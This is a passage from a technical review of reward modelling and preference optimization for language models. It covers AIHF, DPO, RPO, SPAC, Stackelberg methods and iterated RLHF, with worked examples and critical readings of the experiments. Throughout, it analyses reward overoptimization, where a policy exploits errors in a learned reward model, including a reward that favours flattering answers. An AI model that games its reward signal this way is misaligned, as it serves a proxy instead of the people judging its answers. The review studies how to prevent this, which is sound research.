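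AIHF doesn't reward making labels predictable, because the policy can't change the demonstrations or the comparisons. It also handles response C better than PARL does. If C makes up 87% of the policy's output but never occurs in the demonstrations, the first term of AIHF's objective pushes C's score down with a strength of 0.87, for $w=\beta=1$. If every response has its own score, the whole objective is concave, so training can't get stuck at a high score for C.

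When $w=0$, the reward model depends only on fixed comparisons, and the policy maximizes the reward model's score. The overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also notes that this is the sequential pipeline. Writing the reward in terms of the policy then gives DPO. The same substitution with $w>0$ gives DPO plus a fine-tuning loss, a combination that Li, Zeng and colleagues call Direct AIHF. A third version, Self-Play AIHF, treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison with the policy's own answer.

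They argue that AIHF is more robust than RLHF when one kind of data is scarce. RLHF adds the reward implicit in the demonstrations to the reward from the comparisons, so an unreliable estimate of either can spoil the sum. AIHF roughly averages the two policies, weighted by the amount of data. Suppose there are 100 demonstrations, of which 60 show answer A and 40 show answer B, and each demonstration counts as much as one comparison:

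| Comparisons between A and B | Share of B under RLHF | Share of B under AIHF |
|---|---|---|
| 2, both won by B | 100% | 41% |
| 100, of which B wins 95 | 93% | 68% |

In the first row, RLHF overfits to two labels. In the second, AIHF limits how much the policy improves because it assumes people write each answer as often as they would choose it. Many people can recognize better answers than they would write. A smaller $w$ would reduce this problem but also weaken the link that makes AIHF bilevel.

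The first experiments used Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, 10,000 demonstrations and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A public reward model scored the results. AIHF's average score over three runs eventually exceeded RLHF's, whether training began from a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations alone or on all the preferred answers. In the 1-billion-parameter test, AIHF also stayed closer to the starting policy than RLHF did.

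Li, Zeng and colleagues used AIHF to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons. It did better overall than the other methods on six standard benchmarks, and its reward model did better on RewardBench, a test of reward models, especially on reasoning. The baseline they call RLHF in this experiment is Zephyr-7B-beta, a public model trained with DPO. In simulated robot control, AIHF improved on a policy that had learned to imitate good behaviour, but RLHF did not.

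AIHF's reward model is trained on demonstrations that the baseline's reward model doesn't use, so the gains could come from the extra data instead of from anticipating the policy. Direct AIHF also beat Zephyr, although it is a single loss on fixed data, with no interaction between a reward model and a policy. AIHF's further lead over Direct AIHF is better evidence for the bilevel formulation, but AIHF also has a separate reward model and trains on fresh outputs, which could also explain the lead.

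### When the policy cannot express the reward

The substitution behind DPO and SAIL is exact only if the policy can represent any distribution. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimal policy. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) uses the approximation

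$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)\approx\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0)$$

near the reference parameters $\theta_0$. Close to the reference, DPO can therefore express only rewards that are nearly linear in a limited number of parameters. Ding and colleagues trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, so their policies were more restricted still.

A limited policy class can make DPO move in the wrong direction. Suppose the reference policy gives a good short answer 60% of the time, a harmful short answer 10% of the time and a long answer otherwise. People value these at 2, −10 and 1. Training can change only the overall share of short answers, not the mix of good and harmful ones, and $\beta=1$:

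| Method | Share of short answers | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 0.50 |
| RLHF with a perfect reward model | 53% | 0.62 |
| DPO with unlimited comparisons | 80% | 0.43 |

Short answers win 63% of their comparisons with long ones, so DPO makes them more common. But a few short answers are so harmful that short answers are worth less than long ones on average. A separate reward model can give the harmful answers a score that reflects how bad they are, and the policy is then trained on that score. DPO has to represent harmful and harmless short answers with one number, which reflects how often short answers win. Collecting new comparisons doesn't help, because the share of short answers that are harmful never changes, so online DPO ends at the same 80%.

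The substitution also changes the effect of stopping early. In RLHF, developers can stop training the policy well before it becomes optimal for the reward model. Under DPO, the policy is always exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. Stopping early can still help, but it leaves both the reward and the policy only partly trained.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate proxy reward to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used seven values of $\beta$ and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO uses a squared error to pull the implicit reward gap towards a fixed target, while SLiC stops increasing the gap once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared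 the models' summaries with human ones.

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. With a weak KL constraint, it often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less affected. IPO stayed closer to the reference than the other two losses and declined less. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, $d\,(a-b\log d)$, also fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

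Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences correlated much with the win rate, so a developer can't use either to decide when to stop training. A length penalty did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss not fully determining the policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data consist of two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. DPO's loss is lowest whenever these two have equal implicit rewards. If their reference probabilities are equal, a policy that gives each half the time minimizes the loss, but so can one that almost always gives the third response, which nobody has judged. The loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, so both can fall together while the third rises. In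 a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

The comparisons don't determine a separate reward model's score for the third response either. But developers can inspect or lower that score before training a policy on it. DPO has no such step, because the extrapolated score and the probability of the response are the same thing.

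All these experiments used fixed datasets. Online DPO and SAIL would compare the third response with the others once the policy began to produce it, and people's labels could then correct its probability. As with response C, this works only while the policy still sometimes produces the other responses.

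## Does assuming the worst plausible reward model help?

When nobody has judged a response, the preference data are compatible with almost any score for it. The sequential pipeline uses whichever score the fit happens to produce, and DPO does the same implicitly. Developers who can't collect more labels could instead assume the response is as bad as the data allow. This assumption, called pessimism, comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset.

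### The least favourable reward

Call a reward function plausible if it fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one does:

$$\mathcal R_\delta=\Big\{r:\;\mathcal L(r;\mathcal D)\le\min_{r'}\mathcal L(r';\mathcal D)+\delta\Big\}$$

A pessimistic policy maximizes its score under the plausible reward that suits it least:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R_\delta}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y')\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

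Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a fixed baseline policy. Without it, the adversary could subtract any constant from every score and fit the data just as well.

The earlier prompt has a fair answer A, a good answer B and a rare, worthless answer C. Suppose people compared A with B 47 times and preferred B in 34 cases, and compared C with B once and happened to prefer C. A reward counts as plausible here if its total loss over these comparisons is at most 2 above the minimum. When each pair is considered separately, B's lead over A is 0.96 in the best fit and could be as low as 0.34. C's lead over B has no upper limit in the best fit, but C could also be 1.85 below B. A policy optimized for the worst case therefore favors B, even though C won its only comparison.

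Searching the plausible set is impractical for a large network. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the limit on the loss with a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal L(r;\mathcal D)\Big\}$$

The smaller $\eta$ is, the closer the adversary must stay to the best fit.

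As in STA-RLHF, the policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower, but here the reward model never receives new labels, and it minimizes the same objective that the policy maximizes. At that minimum, a small change in the reward model has no first-order effect on the objective, so the steering term disappears. The ordinary policy gradient is then exact if the least favourable reward is unique. The policy also has no incentive to make the reward model more lenient.

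### From a game to an extra loss

If the possible rewards form a convex set and meet some technical conditions, exchanging the maximum and the minimum doesn't change the resulting policy. The order of moves, which mattered so much in the ferry example, is then irrelevant. After the exchange, the policy's best response has the familiar closed form, and its value is $\beta\log Z(x)$. The reward model therefore minimizes

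$$\eta\,\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,y')\big]+\mathcal L(r;\mathcal D)$$

Writing $r$ in terms of its optimal policy, as DPO does, turns the bracket into $-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Apart from a constant, this leaves

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RPO}}(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

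The second term is a supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO) and use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline. Direct AIHF has the same form, but its designers derived it from demonstrations, without an adversary, so good results from this loss don't specifically support pessimism.

In a variant of the earlier example with an unjudged third response, the first response is now preferred to the second in the only comparison. DPO's loss is lowest when the second has probability zero, but this does not determine how the policy divides its output between the first and the third. The extra fine-tuning term selects the policy that always gives the first response, for any $\eta$ above zero.

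The experiments used two models with about 7 billion parameters, based on Mistral and Gemma, and set $\eta$ to 0.005. DPO training steadily lowered the probability of the preferred responses, and RPO reduced this decline. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to overoptimization. But RPO trains directly on the preferred responses, so their higher probability is not independent evidence of better answers.

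GPT-4's judgements provide a more independent test. On 150 held-out prompts for each model, RPO's win rates against DPO were 56% and 54%, margins that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 also compared the models' answers with its own on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0. RPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 21.2% to 23.3% for the Mistral model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the Gemma model. These gains are small, but RPO's change to the loss takes little extra computation. The study does not plot answer quality against distance from the reference policy, which would show whether RPO delays or prevents the eventual decline.

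### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi$. With high probability, its expected true reward falls short of $\pi$'s by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, scores lie between 0 and $R$, and $\iota$ grows slowly with the complexity of the reward model. The coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ must be finite. With $\Delta^*$ and $\Delta_r$ for the true and modelled score gaps between two responses, it is

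$$C_\pi=\sup_{r}\;\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\Delta^*-\Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(\Delta^*-\Delta_r)^2\big]}}$$

or zero if this is negative. Unlike the coverage coefficient in the earlier bound, $C_\pi$ doesn't depend on where training takes the policy. The data only have to cover some good policy. In the example with A, B and C, if the data and the baseline both come from the reference policy, $C_\pi$ is at most 2.6 for a policy that always answers B. The corresponding limit for a policy that always answers C is 100, but nobody needs a guarantee of doing as well as that policy.

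The bound is very loose in practice. With $R=2$, $C_\pi=1$ and $\iota=3$, and ignoring the KL term, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.2 takes about 1.7 million comparisons. Raising $R$ to 5 multiplies that number by 100,000. The guarantee also applies to RPO only under the convexity condition, which neural networks generally don't satisfy.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that such guarantees need a baseline policy that the data cover well. Developers often lack one when other companies' models wrote the responses. This matters less for RPO as implemented, because the preferred responses come from the dataset.

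Their alternative, PEPO, trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data. It gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies assigns, after correcting for each policy's scale. Suppose three policies give C probabilities of 30%, 1% and 1%. Averaging them would leave C at about 11%, but PEPO keeps it close to 1%. The method samples from one policy and rejects some of its responses, so generation slows down when the policies disagree. Barla and colleagues prove their guarantee for finitely many prompts and responses, and report that PEPO improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion.

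### An adversarial critic

Many pessimistic methods lower the score of each response separately. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-$n$ sampling by choosing the response with the highest score minus a multiple of its estimated uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes rules for ensembles of reward models, including using the lowest score and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The paper argues for a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores instead of a single number.

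*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the policy's average score be a lower bound on its true average. This bound is easier to compute and can be much less cautious. Suppose a policy spreads its output evenly over 100 responses about which the data are equally informative, and each response's score could plausibly be too high by $d$. Lowering each score separately to its worst plausible value reduces the average by $d$. But a single reward model that scored all 100 responses that low would fit the data badly. If the errors in the scores are independent and the loss is roughly quadratic, the worst plausible model lowers the average by only $d/10$.

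Their method, SPAC, alternates between a critic and a policy:

$$f_t=\arg\min_f\Big\{\mathbb E_{\pi_t}[f]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f]+\lambda\,\mathcal L(f;\mathcal D)\Big\},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{f_t(x,y)/\eta}$$

The critic lowers the scores of the policy's current outputs as far as the comparisons allow, and the policy then shifts towards outputs that still score well. The leader's objective, as printed, omits the preference loss that the critic also minimizes, so a steering term would remain. The algorithm avoids this by keeping the critic fixed during each policy update.

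Writing the critic in terms of the policy gives a single loss for each round, which combines a DPO loss with a term that makes the policy's new responses less likely relative to responses in the dataset. Without the DPO loss, the method reduces to SPIN, which trains a policy to imitate demonstrations by contrasting them with its own outputs. One round is ordinary DPO if the DPO loss has overwhelming weight.

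The theorem again requires the data to cover only an optimal policy. With $n$ comparisons and $T$ rounds, the shortfall is of order $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt T$. This bound requires $\lambda$ to grow like $\sqrt n$, which made training numerically unstable. In the experiments, Ji and colleagues therefore set $\lambda$ to 1 and passed the critic's term through a log-sigmoid function, a version the theorem does not cover.

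SPAC raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average score on six standard benchmarks from 60.1 to 63.1, 64.4 and 64.5 after each of three rounds of training on UltraFeedback, with a third of the prompts used in each round. DPO scored 62.0, while SPIN reached 62.7 after one round but fell to 60.6 by the third. SPAC's steadier progress is encouraging, but each method was run with only one random seed, and the benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, not whether people prefer the answers.

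### An adversary that changes the preferences

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, also make the policy the leader, but their follower is a distribution of preferences. Let $\xi$ be the implicit reward gap between the winner and the loser of a comparison. DPO maximizes the average of $\log\sigma(\xi)$. The adversary may change the distribution of gaps by up to $\epsilon$ in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far it moves them on average:

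$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\alpha:\;W_1(\alpha,\hat\alpha_\pi)\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\alpha}\big[\log\sigma(\xi)\big]$$

The adversary doesn't learn from the policy's outputs, as a refitted reward model would.

If the gaps can take any value, this objective has the same solution as DPO. A lemma in the paper shows that the worst case is then exactly the DPO average minus $\epsilon$, and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best. The theoretical comparison with DPO is also flawed, because Chu and colleagues define regret using $\mathbb E_\alpha[\log\sigma(\xi)]$, which depends on the distribution $\alpha$ but not on the policy. This makes regret zero for every policy, so their upper bound for the new method is trivial and their positive lower bound for DPO contradicts the definition.

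Any advantage has to come from the practical algorithm, SSAPO. It limits the range of the gaps, approximates the loss with a few straight lines and uses the adversary's solution to reweight training examples. Training starts with 2,000 labelled comparisons, about a thirtieth of UltraFeedback. The policy then ranks its own responses to new prompts over three rounds. SPA, an earlier method, also lets the policy label its own data but has no adversary. Win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0:

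| Model | Method | Length-corrected win rate | Plain win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B) | DPO on 2,000 comparisons | 9.0% | 7.7% | 6.81 |
| Mistral (7B) | SPA | 15.4% | 21.1% | 6.94 |
| Mistral (7B) | SSAPO | 24.4% | 35.8% | 6.68 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | DPO on 2,000 comparisons | 20.6% | 18.0% | – |
| Llama-3 (8B) | SPA | 21.9% | 25.0% | 7.86 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | SSAPO | 33.3% | 40.1% | 8.03 |

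A public Mistral model trained with DPO on all of UltraFeedback has a length-corrected win rate of 11.8%, so SSAPO reached a much higher win rate with far fewer labels. But most of the improvement came from the policy labelling its own data, since SSAPO's win rate for Mistral was 19.8% even with $\epsilon=0$, which removes the adversary. A small radius of 0.01 worked best, and too large a radius lowered the win rate.

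Changes that should matter little had effects of similar size. Using seven straight lines instead of six makes the approximation more accurate in theory, but the win rate fell from 23.2% to 19.1%. When Chu and colleagues reversed a quarter of the initial labels, Mistral's win rate fell from 26.9% to 19.7%, while Llama-3's rose from 33.3% to 43.7%. They suggest the wrong labels acted as regularization. Variation between runs could also explain much of the change, so without repeated runs we can't tell how much the adversary contributed.

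### Two policies and a fixed judge

Pessimism about rewards still assumes that some reward function describes people's preferences. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the answer that RLHF favours depends on which pairs people compared.

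Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, $p(y\succ y'\mid x)$, which predicts the outcome of each comparison directly. A leader policy $\pi$ commits to a response, and a follower policy $\omega$ sees it and tries to give a better one:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\sum_{y'}\omega(y'\mid x,y)\;p(y\succ y'\mid x)$$

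Each policy also has a KL penalty. Without these penalties, the leader in the example chooses A, because the best reply to A wins only 60% of the time, compared with 65% for B and 75% for C. If the players moved simultaneously, the equilibrium policy would give A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%.

The follower is also useful after training. If the three groups were equally large, a user who drew three independent answers from the simultaneous-move solution would see their favourite 70% of the time. Repeatedly using the follower to improve on the last answer would produce every answer in the cycle in three steps.

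The leader anticipates another policy's reply, whereas the policy in STA-RLHF anticipates a change in the reward model that scores it. The preference model here stays fixed, so the leader and the other policy can both still exploit its errors. This formulation addresses preferences that a single score can't represent, but it does not by itself reduce overoptimization.

In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the preference model favoured the leader's responses over the original model's 73% of the time, and the follower's 80% of the time. The leader roughly tied with a method for finding the simultaneous-move equilibrium, while the follower beat that method in 59% of comparisons. In a larger test, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a length-corrected win rate of 8.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0 before training. The leader reached 35.0% and the follower 44.6%, although the follower's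 answers take two rounds of generation. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.7% for the leader but fell to 61.9% for the follower. The original model also did worse in the follower's role, at 59.9%, so the drop comes mainly from the longer prompt rather than training.

### Searching for disagreement

Formenti and colleagues use two adversarial policies that move in the same order but compete over the variance of an ensemble's predictions. The leader commits to a response that should keep the variance low, and the follower then looks for an alternative that raises it. Variance suits this game better than a measure of how close the average prediction is to an even split. The follower could maximize that measure by copying the leader's response, since every model would then predict even odds.

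The game has a unique equilibrium when both policies have KL penalties. With finitely many prompts and responses, the proposed algorithm converges to this equilibrium, and its distance from it shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The convergence result also answers a question that Pásztor and colleagues left open, because their game is a special case. The ensemble stays frozen, unlike the reward model in iterated RLHF, so training either policy doesn't require accounting for a refit.

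The ensemble consisted of five preference models with 1.5 billion parameters, and another language model, the oracle, supplied the correct labels. On held-out comparisons, the ensemble agreed with the oracle 92% of the time in the tenth with the least variance and 59% in the tenth with the most. Formenti and colleagues then flagged any generated pair whose variance was at least as high as that of the top tenth of the untrained policies' pairs. Pairs that were both flagged and misjudged by the ensemble made up 9.6% of all pairs from the trained policies and 4.4% of all pairs from the untrained policies.

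This doubles the number of errors found per generated pair, but people's labels cost far more than generated text. Only 29.7% of the trained policies' flagged pairs contained an error. Among the untrained policies' pairs, 34.3% contained an error overall, and probably around 44% of the flagged ones did, since about a tenth met the threshold. A developer with a fixed labelling budget might therefore find more errors by generating many pairs from untrained policies and labelling those with the highest variance. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether labelling the pairs and retraining on them improves the ensemble.

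### The price of caution

Pessimism gives up gains whenever a high score for a rare response is correct. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the reward model gives C an 8, and compare a policy that trusts this score with one that uses C's worst plausible score, 1.85 below B's. Both have $\beta=1$ and the correct scores for A and B:

| C's true value | True utility if the policy trusts the score | True utility if it assumes the worst |
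|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 1.63 |
| 8 | 7.16 | 1.65 |

The cautious policy does about equally well whether or not surprising scores are correct. If they were correct more than about 20% of the time, trusting them would do better on average than caution. Developers may still prefer caution, because one very bad outcome can matter more than several missed improvements, but the choice depends on how often surprising scores are correct.

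Caution also helps only where the data leave the reward uncertain. If people consistently prefer flattering answers, many comparisons support a high score for flattery, so every plausible reward model scores it highly. RPO might even make flattery more common, since it trains the policy to imitate the preferred answers. Ensembles have a similar weakness when all their members have learned the same mistake.

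When developers can collect more labels, they can check whether a surprising score is right. If C's true reward were 8, it would have about a 98% chance of beating B in all ten new comparisons. If its true reward were 0, that would almost never happen. Optimistic methods therefore favour uncertain outputs so that people will judge them.

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, show that changing one sign turns a pessimistic method into an optimistic one. With $J^*(r)$ for the highest KL-penalized score that any policy can achieve under $r$, they choose the reward by solving

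$$\min_r\;\Big\{\mathcal L(r;\mathcal D)-s\,\alpha\,J^*(r)\Big\}$$

Setting $s=-1$ favours rewards under which even the best policy scores modestly, while $s=+1$ favours rewards that promise a lot. To fix the zero point, they require the average reward to be zero under a chosen calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The same substitution as before then gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+s\,\alpha\beta\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

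With $s=-1$, this has the same form as RPO and pulls the policy towards the calibration policy's responses, while $s=+1$ pushes the policy away from them. Mei and colleagues prove guarantees for both versions with linear reward models and report improvements on a summarization task and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

The optimistic version is safe only with fresh labels. In the example with three responses and one comparison, using the preferred response as the calibration policy would move the policy towards the third response, which nobody has judged. Having people compare that response with the others would then give the reward model new training data. If training continues on the old data instead, the policy will overoptimize the reward model, which pessimism was meant to prevent.

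## Is retraining the reward model on fresh outputs enough?

Fresh labels might also make it unnecessary to anticipate how the policy will respond to the reward model. Iterated RLHF uses these labels to correct the reward model and needs no hypergradient, so it is the main alternative to the bilevel methods.

### The second round

In the earlier example with a fair answer A, a good answer B and a worthless answer C, scoring C at 8 instead of 0 led to a policy that gives C 87% of the time and has a true utility of 0.22. Suppose developers draw 100 pairs of answers from this policy and ask people to compare the answers in each pair. About 23 pairs contain C and another answer, up from 2 when the pairs came from the reference policy. C should win only about 4 of the 23, so its refitted score falls to about 0. Training from the reference policy again with the same penalty gives a true utility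 of about 1.63. Correct scores would have produced the same policy in the first round, so anticipating the trained policy when fitting the reward model would correct nothing further.

PARL's hypergradient needs the same kind of fresh comparisons. Anticipating the policy's response to the reward model could have prevented the bad first round only with information about C that the original comparisons lacked.

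Retraining works less well if few of the new pairs are informative. If the policy gave C 99% of the time, only 2 pairs in 100 would contain C and another answer, the same as at the start. Developers can avoid this by pairing each of the policy's responses with one from the reference policy. In the example, that raises the number of informative pairs from 23 to 86. Labels may also be too scarce. With only five pairs per prompt, all drawn from the trained policy, about 27% of prompts like this one would get no comparison that could correct C's score.

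Another danger is forgetting. After the correction, the policy gives C only 0.2% of the time, so 100 new pairs have a 64% chance of containing no comparison between C and another answer. If developers fit the next reward model to those pairs alone, C's score is extrapolation again and could return to 8. The table shows the true utility after each round if this happens whenever C becomes rare, and if the scores are otherwise correct from the second round on:

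| Comparisons used | KL penalty measured from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All so far | Reference policy | 0.22 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Latest only | Reference policy | 0.22 | 1.63 | 0.22 | 1.63 |
| All so far | Previous policy | 0.22 | 0.85 | 1.64 | 1.92 |

Using only the latest comparisons makes the policy oscillate. Measuring the penalty from the previous policy slows the recovery, because each policy starts with its predecessor's tendency to choose C. The policy eventually reaches a higher utility because each round allows another step away from the reference policy, which has the same effect as weakening the original penalty. Errors in later reward models would also accumulate from round to round.

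More labels don't help a reward model that is too simple to fit them. With such a model, anticipating the policy's response can help, but it can also do harm, as in the earlier example where the reward model could only distinguish long answers from short ones.

### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Wolf and colleagues tested how overoptimization changes over four rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy with reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

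With a single round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. After four rounds, each restarting from the reference policy, the gold score stayed positive at similar distances, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most methods improved little after the third round, and every configuration still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

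The researchers varied one part of the loop at a time:

| Part of the loop | Option | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Pool all rounds | Closed the gap fastest and gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Comparisons | Sample from all rounds, keeping the total fixed | Closed the gap more slowly |
| Comparisons | Use only the latest round | Closed the gap slowest, but still clearly beat a single round |
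| Reward model | Average the scores or weights of all models so far | About as good as the newest model alone at 70 million parameters |
| Reward model | Use the lowest score from any model so far | Improved greatly at 160 million parameters and approached the results of pooled data |
| Starting policy | Reference policy | Most robust |
| Starting policy | Blend of earlier policies | Improved steadily, but did not rescue badly overoptimized runs |
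| Starting policy | Previous policy | Overoptimized again in round two and did not recover |

Averaging the scores of several reward models also worked much better at the larger size. Pooling comparisons from all rounds gives the reward model four times as many by the last round, so some of its advantage comes from having more data. Using only the latest round keeps the number of comparisons the same, so its success shows that replacing old comparisons with new ones helps even without more labels.

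When each round's policy starts from its predecessor, the results are worse than the closed form suggests. In the example with C, such a policy recovers within a few rounds, but only because the calculation assumes that training always finds the optimum. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. After long training, the policy's outputs vary so little that it rarely produces the better responses it would need to learn from.

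Average scores can also hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, so the researchers put both sets of scores on a common scale and compared their whole distributions using maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the discrepancy first fell as the policy approached the outputs the reward model was trained on, then rose again as the policy moved further away. It rose fastest in the first round. Each refit thus makes the reward model reliable on a wider range of outputs, but a policy that trains for long enough can still move outside that range.

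The convergence guarantee from performative prediction generally doesn't cover iterated RLHF. Iterated RLHF still improved steadily in Wolf and colleagues' experiments when they pooled the data and restarted from the reference policy. However, their labels came from a gold model, which is perfectly consistent, and human labels would leave more errors.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Developers who can't afford new labels can make the old ones count differently. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model to the original comparisons but weight each one by how much more likely the current policy $\pi_i$ is to produce that pair than the reference policy was:

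$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The chance that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ does not depend on which policy produced them, so it cancels. With unlimited data, the weighted average of the loss over old pairs equals the ordinary average over pairs from the current policy. The method does not compute a hypergradient, because it treats the weights as fixed while fitting the reward model.

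Reweighting matters when the reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. If it is fitted to the reference policy's outputs, it uses its limited capacity on responses that the current policy no longer gives. In the example with C, reweighting gives a comparison between C and B about 1,100 times the weight of one between A and B. But reweighting can't supply missing information. If C won its only comparison by chance, reweighting makes the fit depend even more on that misleading label.

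The main tests again used a gold model for both labels and evaluation. These are win rates against reference answers:

| Task and model | DPO | Standard RLHF | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia (1B) | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia (2.8B) | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia (6.9B) | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
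| Chat, Pythia (1B) | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for standard RLHF and 1.7 for the new method. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The weights probably didn't produce most of these gains. Importance weights for whole responses vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 in the language-model experiments. At that power, a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely keeps about 90% of its weight, so the refit is almost an ordinary one. Powers of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, with no clear trend.

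At each refit, the method also starts measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the reference policy. In a test with one seed, standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The new penalty accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The test didn't include a run that refit the reward model with equal weights, so it doesn't show how much of the rest comes from reweighting. A small two-dimensional simulation, with unflattened weights and a reward model of only four hidden units, gives clearer support for reweighting. Repeated reweighting brought the policy close to the optimum, while standard PPO stagnated.

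### Updating both models in turn

Other methods keep the reward model current without asking people to label each new batch of outputs. The table gives the main result for each, next to a baseline from the same study. The benchmarks differ, so results can't be compared across rows.

| Method | Source of training signal for the reward model | Hypergradient? | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
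| Jia's meta-learning | Fixed comparisons from several topics | Yes | 67% win rate on new topics | 60%, PPO |
| Mutual-Taught | Assumes newer outputs beat older ones | No | 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 47.2%, iterated DPO |
| Cooper | Correct answers and corrupted copies | No | 0.54% gain in average accuracy | – |
| R2M | Its own scores | No | 35.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 29.5%, frozen reward model |
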